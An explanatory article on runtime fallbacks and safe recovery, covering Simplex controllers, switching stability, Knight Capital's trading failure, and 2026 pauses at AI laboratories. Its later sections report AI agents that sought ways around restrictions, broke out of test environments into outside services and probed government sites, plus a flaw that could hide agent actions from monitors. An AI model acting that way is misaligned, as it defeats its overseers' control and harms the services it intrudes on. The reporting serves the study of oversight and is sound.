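Most remedies for false alarms make the system wait for more evidence. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s might have a monitor that takes ten readings a second, each with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real failure. A second sensor, which takes 0.3 seconds longer, confirms 90 per cent of real failures and 5 per cent of false alarms.

| Remedy | Effect on needless fallbacks | Cost after a true alarm | Main weakness |
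|---|---|---|---|
| Require three alarms in a row | Removes isolated errors | About 0.26 s, or 5 m | A shadow can last for many readings |
| Wait one second | Removes most brief errors | 1 s, or 20 m | Too slow near an obstacle |
| Require a second sensor to agree | Cuts them from 10 to 0.5 in 10,000 hours | 0.3 s, or 6 m | Misses 11 per cent of failures instead of 1 |
| Brake gently for one second, then decide | Just as many interventions, but most are mild | About 13 m of extra stopping distance | Frequent slowing annoys passengers and other drivers |

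The second sensor raises the share of alarms that are true from 9 to 64 per cent, but this doesn't necessarily make the car safer. If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 100, the single monitor prevents 99 units of harm in 10,000 hours and causes 10, a net gain of 89. With the second sensor, the car prevents 89.1 units and causes 0.5, a net gain of 88.6, which the added delay would reduce further. If a needless stop did 5 units of harm, the net gain would be 49 with the single monitor and 86.6 with both. A second sensor is therefore most useful where needless fallbacks do the most harm, and less useful if fog or glare can mislead both sensors at once.

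A car that brakes gently at once can stop in a shorter distance than one that waits. A car that continues at 20 m/s for a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 53 metres to stop. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that first second, it needs 46. If the alarm is false, the car has lost only 2 m/s, and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows equally ends up 3 metres closer. This is why RESCUE's milder response to the same alarms was less disruptive than a reset.

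How long a system can wait depends on whether the fallback would still work afterwards. If an alarm suggests that the brakes may deliver only 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 67 metres to stop, so it can take a second to confirm the alarm only if the obstacle is at least 87 metres away. Uber's system waited a fixed one second when the pedestrian was only 1.2 seconds away. At the first detection, 5.6 seconds before the impact, a car at 20 m/s would have had 112 metres left, and braking at just 2 m/s² would have stopped it in 100. However, a car that brakes at every first detection would also slow down for many people and objects near the road that never enter its lane.

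## Returning to normal operation

A needless fallback does less harm if it ends soon, but a system that ends a justified fallback too early returns to the same danger. After a boundary trigger, the system only has to move away from the edge of the safe region before it resumes normal operation. After an invalidation alarm, someone also has to determine which model the system can now rely on.

### Temporary and terminal recovery

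A recovery is temporary if normal operation resumes afterwards, and terminal if it doesn't. The 2017 edition of ASTM F3269 gives examples that fit each kind. An aircraft that returns to level flight can continue its mission, but one that lands or deploys a flight recovery system, such as a parachute, has ended its flight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also lists intermediate options. A vehicle can briefly correct its course, continue at reduced speed, or halt in a safe state that it can leave again. If it aborts, it returns to its starting point or enters a safe state that it can't leave.

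According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system must notify the pilot when a temporary recovery starts and ends. The system also has a failed mode for when a supporting subsystem isn't working. It must not start a recovery in this mode, and it must leave the mode once the failure is gone. This is reasonable if its monitors can reliably detect both the failure and the repair.

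Air France 447 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a system should return to normal operation. The flight directors came back automatically and may have misled the pilot. The control law never returned to normal, even after the airspeed readings had recovered. Normal law includes stall protection, but returning to it would have meant relying on three airspeed probes that had just iced up together.

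### Neural Simplex

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, explains that in the original Simplex architecture, an advanced controller that issues an unrecoverable command stays disabled until a person re-enables it. This prevents the controller from repeating its mistake, but the baseline controller may be unable to finish the task. Their design therefore returns control to the advanced controller automatically, and retrains that controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller is running.

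While the baseline controller is running, the network keeps proposing commands, but the system doesn't execute them. Software simulates one step of each proposal and retrains the network on the result, with a large penalty for any command that would take the system out of the recoverable region. The network has to learn from its own bad proposals. In a test with an inverted pendulum, networks trained with penalties never issued an unrecoverable command, while networks trained only on safe replacement commands issued one in all 1,000 runs.

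Let FSC(s, a) mean that command a in state s would trigger a switch to the baseline controller. One version of the return rule simulates the network's commands π(s) for the next T steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger a switch:

RSC(s_t) = ¬FSC(s_t, π(s_t)) ∧ … ∧ ¬FSC(s_{t+T}, π(s_{t+T})).

A simpler version returns control when the state is more than a set distance from every state that would trigger a switch. The printed formula uses the largest of these distances, but the rule makes sense only with the smallest.

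Phan and colleagues tested the simpler version on a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 retraining updates. They then ran the network without the baseline controller from 1,000 starting points.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
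| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover met. However, the obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the table gives little evidence of how the network would do elsewhere.

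The second study simulated an artificial pancreas that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline controller turns off the pump, since nothing in the system can counteract an excessive dose. The study used a deliberately undertrained network, which triggered a switch in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

These results depend on a correct model of the rover or patient, because the system uses the same model to decide when to switch, when to return and which commands to penalise. If a real patient reacted more strongly to insulin than the model predicts, retraining could teach the network to give doses that are safe only in the simulation. Phan and colleagues leave such deviations from the model to future work.

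### How switching can destabilise a system

Nagarajan and colleagues warn that a system that returns control may start chattering, or switching rapidly between controllers. Chattering can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

Suppose a vehicle has a position error x and a heading error y, in suitable units. At each step, the two controllers change them as follows:

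- The advanced controller changes x to 0.5x + 2y and y to 0.5y.
- The baseline controller changes x to 0.5x and y to 2x + 0.5y.

Either controller alone would eventually remove both errors. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the advanced controller alone reduces the combined error, √(x² + y²), to 0.38 after six steps. But if the controllers alternate at every step, the errors become (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), then (9, 2.125), and the combined error reaches 88 after six steps. Each controller temporarily enlarges one error, and the other takes over before that error has shrunk.

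If the model were correct, the Simplex rule would keep the vehicle inside the recoverable region despite chattering, so chattering would cause wear and a rough ride but no crash. After an invalidation alarm, that region may be wrong, so the rule may not prevent a crash.

One way to prevent repeated switching is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for leaving and returning to normal operation. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, its network loses control about 0.49 metres from an obstacle and regains it only at 0.81 metres. This gap of 0.32 metres is too wide for sensor noise of a few centimetres to cause repeated switching. Even if the rover heads for the obstacle at top speed as soon as the network regains control, it takes 0.4 seconds, or four steps, to cross the gap.

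The other fix is a minimum dwell time, during which the active controller has to stay in control. In a safety system, the minimum can apply only to the baseline controller, because it must be able to take over at any moment. In the example with two errors, a minimum of five steps isn't enough, because the errors eventually grow by 28 per cent per cycle if the advanced controller acts for one step and the baseline controller for five. With a minimum of six steps, the combined error shrinks by at least a fifth per cycle, however long the advanced controller stays in charge.

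### Why reaching a safe state doesn't restore the model

Suppose the car's monitor has rejected the assumption that its brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², because they managed only 4 m/s² on a wet road. The baseline controller slows the car to 10 m/s, and the nearest obstacle is 100 metres away. The car would need 8.3 metres to stop under the old model and 12.5 metres with the weaker brakes. It is safe in both cases, so its safety is not evidence that the old model is correct. If the car resumed normal driving with that model, it could again wait until it was 36.4 metres from an obstacle before braking from 20 m/s, when it needs about 53.5 metres.

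The absence of further alarms during the fallback isn't evidence that the old model is right, because both models predict the same result when the car brakes gently. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two models only if they give it different probabilities. If the old model was 91 per cent likely to be wrong after the alarm, that probability is the same after a hundred gentle stops.

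A half-second test of full braking would distinguish the two models. The car should lose at least 3 m/s under the old model, but only 2 m/s if the brakes deliver 4 m/s². Even a loss of 3 m/s or more may only mean that the road has dried. The claim that the brakes always deliver 6 m/s² would still be false, and the car could crash in the next shower.

### What a return after a model alarm requires

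The car needs four things before it can resume normal driving with a new guarantee.

1. Someone, or the system itself, has to diagnose the error. Worn brake pads would also weaken braking on dry roads, while a drifting accelerometer would disagree with speeds measured by satellite. If the cause remains uncertain, the new model has to allow for every plausible explanation.
2. Engineers then repair or widen the model. New brake pads might make the old model true again. For wet roads, they could assume braking of only 3.5 m/s², or keep the whole set of models that still fit the data.
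3. The new model needs a new proof, covering the baseline controller and the switching rule. With 3.5 m/s², the switching distance from 20 m/s rises from 36.4 to 60.9 metres. If engineers have already proved the rule for every braking strength from 1 to 8 m/s², the car can insert the new value itself. If the brakes also respond late when wet, the equations change and the old proof no longer applies.
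4. The monitor has to restart against the new model, using data that played no part in the repair. In the gambler's test, this means resetting the wealth to 1.

The fourth requirement is easy to neglect because the old data seem to confirm the repair. Suppose engineers record ten hard stops and set the new minimum to the weakest braking among them. The new model fits all ten, so its error rate appears to be zero. But if conditions stay the same, the next stop is as likely as each of the first ten to be the weakest of the eleven, so the new assumption has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 per cent) of failing on that stop. The chance that it fails at least once in the next ten stops is one half.

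The more adjustable values a model has, the more its error on the data used to fit it underestimates its error on new data. If engineers fit a linear model with four adjustable values to ten measurements, its average squared error on those measurements is 0.6 times the variance of the sensor noise. On ten new measurements under the same conditions, it is 1.4 times the variance.

Reusing the old data also delays the next alarm. Engineers chose the new model to fit those data, so a gambler who bet against it on them would probably lose money and have less wealth when new data arrived. If that wealth were 0.1 instead of 1, the monitor in the windy-line example would need about 118 steps to detect the wind instead of 67.

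Engineers can avoid this by setting aside some recordings before the repair, provided these include the conditions that caused the alarm. They may need many, because ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 independent hard stops. A single car would take a long time to collect these in normal traffic, so the manufacturer would probably have to use a test track or combine data from many cars. Until there is enough data, the car could drive at a speed that is safe under weaker assumptions.

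Each additional attempt to return gives a wrong model another chance to pass the test. If it has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A system should therefore not keep trying until it passes. After several failed returns, it is better to make the recovery terminal and have engineers investigate.

### Who authorises the return

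Spacecraft in safe mode usually wait for people on Earth to authorise a return to normal operation. NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. A radio signal took about four and a half hours each way, so controllers waited about nine hours for each reply. They traced the problem to a timing conflict in the commands for preparing the flyby, and no similar operation remained before the flyby. The spacecraft resumed its scientific work on 7 July.

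New Horizons could wait because it was coasting through nearly empty space and had enough power. It could also communicate with Earth, unlike Mars Global Surveyor, whose antenna pointed away from Earth after it entered safe mode. A design that relies on people to authorise the return to normal operation therefore has to protect the communication link and the power supply during the fallback.

For driverless vehicles, the European Commission distinguishes moving a stopped vehicle from resuming normal operation. An operator can request a move to a better place at up to 6 km/h without restarting normal operation, and the automated system drives there with whatever capability it still has. The system can assume little about the brakes, because the vehicle stops from 6 km/h in 1.4 metres even if it decelerates at only 1 m/s². But the system still has to detect anyone in the vehicle's path or underneath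 it.

Before the vehicle can leave the minimal-risk condition, an operator, the vehicle's own checks or both must confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. If the rules also permit manual driving for recovery, a person can steer the vehicle by remote control at up to 6 km/h, from no more than 10 metres away and with the vehicle in direct view. This provision seems intended partly for vehicles whose fault remains, so it is unclear how it fits with the confirmation requirement. For automated valet parking, the European Commission added in 2026 that a car may leave the minimal-risk condition if a driver switches to manual mode and drives it.

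After a crash, the automated system may resume normal operation only once an operator or its own checks have confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe operational state. This requirement might not have stopped the Cruise taxi in San Francisco from dragging the pedestrian, because it was performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre and hadn't resumed normal operation.

Self-checks can establish that a camera works again or that a computer has restarted. After an invalidation alarm, they are much weaker evidence that the system can safely return to normal operation, especially if they use the rejected model. On the wet road, every component of the car may pass its check even though the braking assumption is still wrong. An operator who sees only the check results has no better basis for authorising the return than the checks themselves. The operator also needs to know which assumption failed and what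 has changed since.

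## Fallbacks for software agents and general AI systems

A self-driving car parked at the roadside does little harm while an operator decides whether it may drive again. A program that buys shares, orders medicine or writes to customers can stop within milliseconds, but stopping does not undo its earlier purchases, orders or messages. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* contrasts digital systems, where a wrong prediction may degrade information or a service, with robots, where it may injure someone. The potential harm from a software agent that can spend money and change records falls somewhere between the two, because other people and programs act on what it does.

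### Why doing nothing can cause harm

Suppose an AI agent has to move a hospital's orders for a drug to a cheaper supplier. The hospital has a five-day supply, and according to the agent's world model, the new supplier delivers within three days. The agent cancels the standing order with the old supplier. Then its monitor raises an invalidation alarm, because the new supplier's latest deliveries to other customers took eight days.

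If the agent stops now, no more of the drug is on its way and the hospital runs out after five days. If it carries on and places the new order, the hospital has none for three days. The best response is to reorder from the old supplier, which delivers in two days. The agent has to do this while at least two days' stock remains, so it has a recoverable region much like a car's. If staff check the stock only every two days, they see five days' worth, then three, then one, so they have to reorder when they see three.

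Designers can avoid much of the problem by changing the sequence of steps. If the agent places the new order first and cancels the old one only after the new order's first delivery, it can stop at any point without interrupting the supply, though the hospital pays for some surplus stock.

### Five responses and what each leaves behind

| Response | What it achieves | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
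| Pause | The agent takes no further actions | Orders and messages already sent, and deadlines that pass in the meantime |
| Withdraw permissions | Other systems refuse the agent's requests | Data it has copied, and programs it has started elsewhere |
| Roll back | Software or records return to a saved version | Anything outside the saved copy |
| Run compensating transactions | New actions offset earlier ones | Costs, delays and disclosed secrets |
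| Hand over to a person | Someone with wider knowledge decides | Whatever happens before that person understands the situation |

Withdrawing permissions is more dependable than asking the agent to pause, because the agent doesn't have to cooperate. The withdrawal can also be partial, so the hospital's agent could lose permission to cancel orders but still be allowed to reorder from approved suppliers. If it lost every permission at once, it couldn't repair what it had left half finished.

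Rollback can make correct records false. If the hospital restores yesterday's database, the old standing order reappears in its records even though the supplier has already cancelled it. Staff might wait for a delivery that nobody is preparing. A rollback also deletes legitimate changes made since the backup, such as a pharmacist's correction to a dose.

A compensating transaction is a new action, such as a refund for a mistaken payment, so it depends on a world model too. If an agent tries to reorder from its old supplier, the supplier may have sold its stock to someone else. If the confirmation gets lost, the agent might order twice unless each order carries a number that lets the supplier discard duplicates. Long tasks are harder to reverse. If an agent has taken 20 actions and has an independent 98 per cent chance of offsetting each, it has only about a 67 per cent chance of offsetting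 them all. Some actions, such as emailing someone a secret, can't be offset at all.

A person can telephone the supplier or borrow stock from another hospital, options the agent's designers may not have foreseen. But the person first has to find out which steps the agent has completed and which are still in progress. The handover therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

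### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

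In July 2012, Knight's technicians installed new code to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had previously activated Power Peg. But a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

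Knight's staff tried to fix the fault while the program continued to trade. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. If the flagged orders were spread evenly, this raised the share that reached the faulty code from one in eight to all of them.

A rollback is safe only if the restored version suits present conditions. The old software had worked with the old orders, but the flag's meaning had since changed. The staff's diagnosis was also incomplete. They apparently suspected the new code because it had changed most recently, which is often reasonable, but the fault occurred because one server was missing that code.

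In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Halting the program earlier would have limited these positions but couldn't have removed those already built up. To remove them, Knight had to sell the unwanted shares and buy back the others at whatever price the market offered. It lost over $460 million, or about 7 per cent of the combined positions.

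Even this didn't reverse all the effects. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Other investors who traded during those minutes got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise, and Knight's later trades didn't correct those prices.

Knight had evidence of the fault before trading began. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool relied on a person to notice problems, but it didn't display the limits that person was supposed to enforce, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

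An automatic limit would have been much faster. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to the program that sent the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within about a second. An even simpler check could have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Like the check on Sha's sorting program, this requires no model of the market, because the program should never buy more shares than customers ordered.

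The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting would have delayed some customers' orders, but Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute. Suppose a needless ten-minute interruption cost $100,000 and a necessary one saved $100 million. Under the decision rule for doubtful alarms, staff should disconnect if the chance of a serious fault is above 0.1 per cent. Under pressure, they would rarely reach that conclusion unless someone had worked it out beforehand.

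In its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the market, the SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million.

### What proposals for provably safe AI assume

Knight's program had a narrow task, so its designers could have written down what it must never do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees for much more general systems. It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. Its proposed fallback, described in the first section, is to disable the system or switch to a backup with weaker assumptions.

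For such a backup to carry a guarantee, engineers would have to verify at least four things:

1. The monitor detects the model error while the backup can still succeed.
2. The backup meets its specification from every state in which it might take over, including half-finished tasks.
3. The backup's assumptions remain true when those of the main system fail, since otherwise a common-cause failure could defeat both.
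4. The main system can't disable, delay or mislead the monitor and the switch.

The fourth is harder here than in the original Simplex architecture, which was designed for accidental faults. An AI system that can find flaws in software might find one in its own monitor.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on these ideas through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA described the programme's original aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes a possible application with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Engineers would certify the behaviour of all three together, because separate proofs may rely on incompatible assumptions. The thesis also proposes monitors that check whether observations are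 consistent with the mathematical model of the environment.

This certified combination is now a longer-term aim. Ammann, who directs the programme, explains that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the initial focus, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The first-phase projects continue, including one on medicine supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

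ARIA adds that its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available has proved false. This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because even a perfect fallback cannot protect people from an AI system that someone runs without it.

A common criticism of provably safe AI is that nobody can adequately model people, markets or biology. Ammann's thesis partly answers this by allowing for uncertainty that can't be expressed as a single probability. Ammann also accepts that in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This concession is sensible, but a consistent model can still be false. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on runtime monitoring and a conservative fallback to protect against such errors, so the criticism also applies to the fallback's model.

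Critics can also object that "conservative" has no clear meaning for a general system. One kind of specification in Ammann's thesis limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. In the hospital, doing nothing after the cancellation leaves patients without the drug, so an agent that did only slightly better could satisfy the limit. Comparing the outcome with doing nothing from the start of the task solves this particular problem, but designers would still need to define an acceptable fallback for each kind of task.

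The third difficulty is that proofs have historically required much more work as systems grew. Ammann expects AI agents to do most of this work while a small, trusted program checks the results. Verified software has already worked in practice. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks in tests that included a crewed helicopter. But even if proofs become easy to produce, people will still have to judge whether the specifications and assumptions are right. The thesis acknowledges that trust will increasingly depend on these.

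Funding for the applications is still modest. ARIA expected to make only a small number of awards from its autumn 2026 call for proposals, according to *Safeguarded AI*, and planned to notify applicants on 30 November.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI laboratories haven't waited for verified backups. When their safety assumptions failed in 2026, managers decided which work to stop.

OpenAI had relied partly on its models giving up when they met a restriction. It explained in a July post that earlier models would stop and return to the user, but a new long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI paused that model's internal deployment.

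In a more serious failure later the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had intended most of its agents to remain isolated from one another and hadn't enabled internet access in many of the training environments involved. The incident worked like an invalidation alarm by showing that an assumption behind the safeguards was false.

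OpenAI's fallback was mainly to withdraw permissions from its most capable models. It first stopped them from running in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to execute code and assessed each task before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

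OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A second reason for this pause was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety rules. This reason is closer to a boundary trigger because the company had defined the level in advance.

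OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It continued with smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as their developers intend.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for doubtful alarms. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Pausing when in doubt is the right default for research, where a needless stop mostly wastes time and money. But an agent can do a great deal in the hour this process allows, and Knight lost its $460 million in less time than that.

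In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed shortly before announcing the pause. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI also expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

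This pause ended on 1 October after 11 days. OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its own restricted environments, and the agents found new ways to escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses and resumed training without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out a less trivial route that a capable agent might exploit.

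In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a review of OpenAI earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

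These pauses were organisational decisions, and no verified controller took over. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. It diagnosed the faults, repaired them and tested the repairs, which is part of what a return after a model alarm requires. But "confident" isn't a measurable threshold, and passing an attack test doesn't prove that no other escape exists. The company could stop safely because a training run can usually wait. Stopping would be riskier for an AI system partway through moving a hospital's drug orders.

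### An automatic stop, and a planned delay

OpenAI has since automated part of the response. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that can stop any research task. The software running a model must get permission from the service before the model produces an answer. A person or a second model that monitors the first can order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. A trading program as fast as Knight's could complete about 52,000 trades in that time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.

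If the service fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers. OpenAI already applied this design to research on its most advanced models in November and planned to extend it to other research within days. Like a lorry's spring brake, the design doesn't need a working computer to reach its safe state. But blocking a model's next answer doesn't stop a program the model has already started elsewhere, so engineers need a separate way to find and end it.

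Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried pausing before a safety incident occurs. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

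A planned delay gives engineers time to find faults before they cause problems, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Anthropic's pause is only partial because smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The pause was still in force in early December, and Amodei said the company would extend it if progress on security wasn't satisfactory by January.
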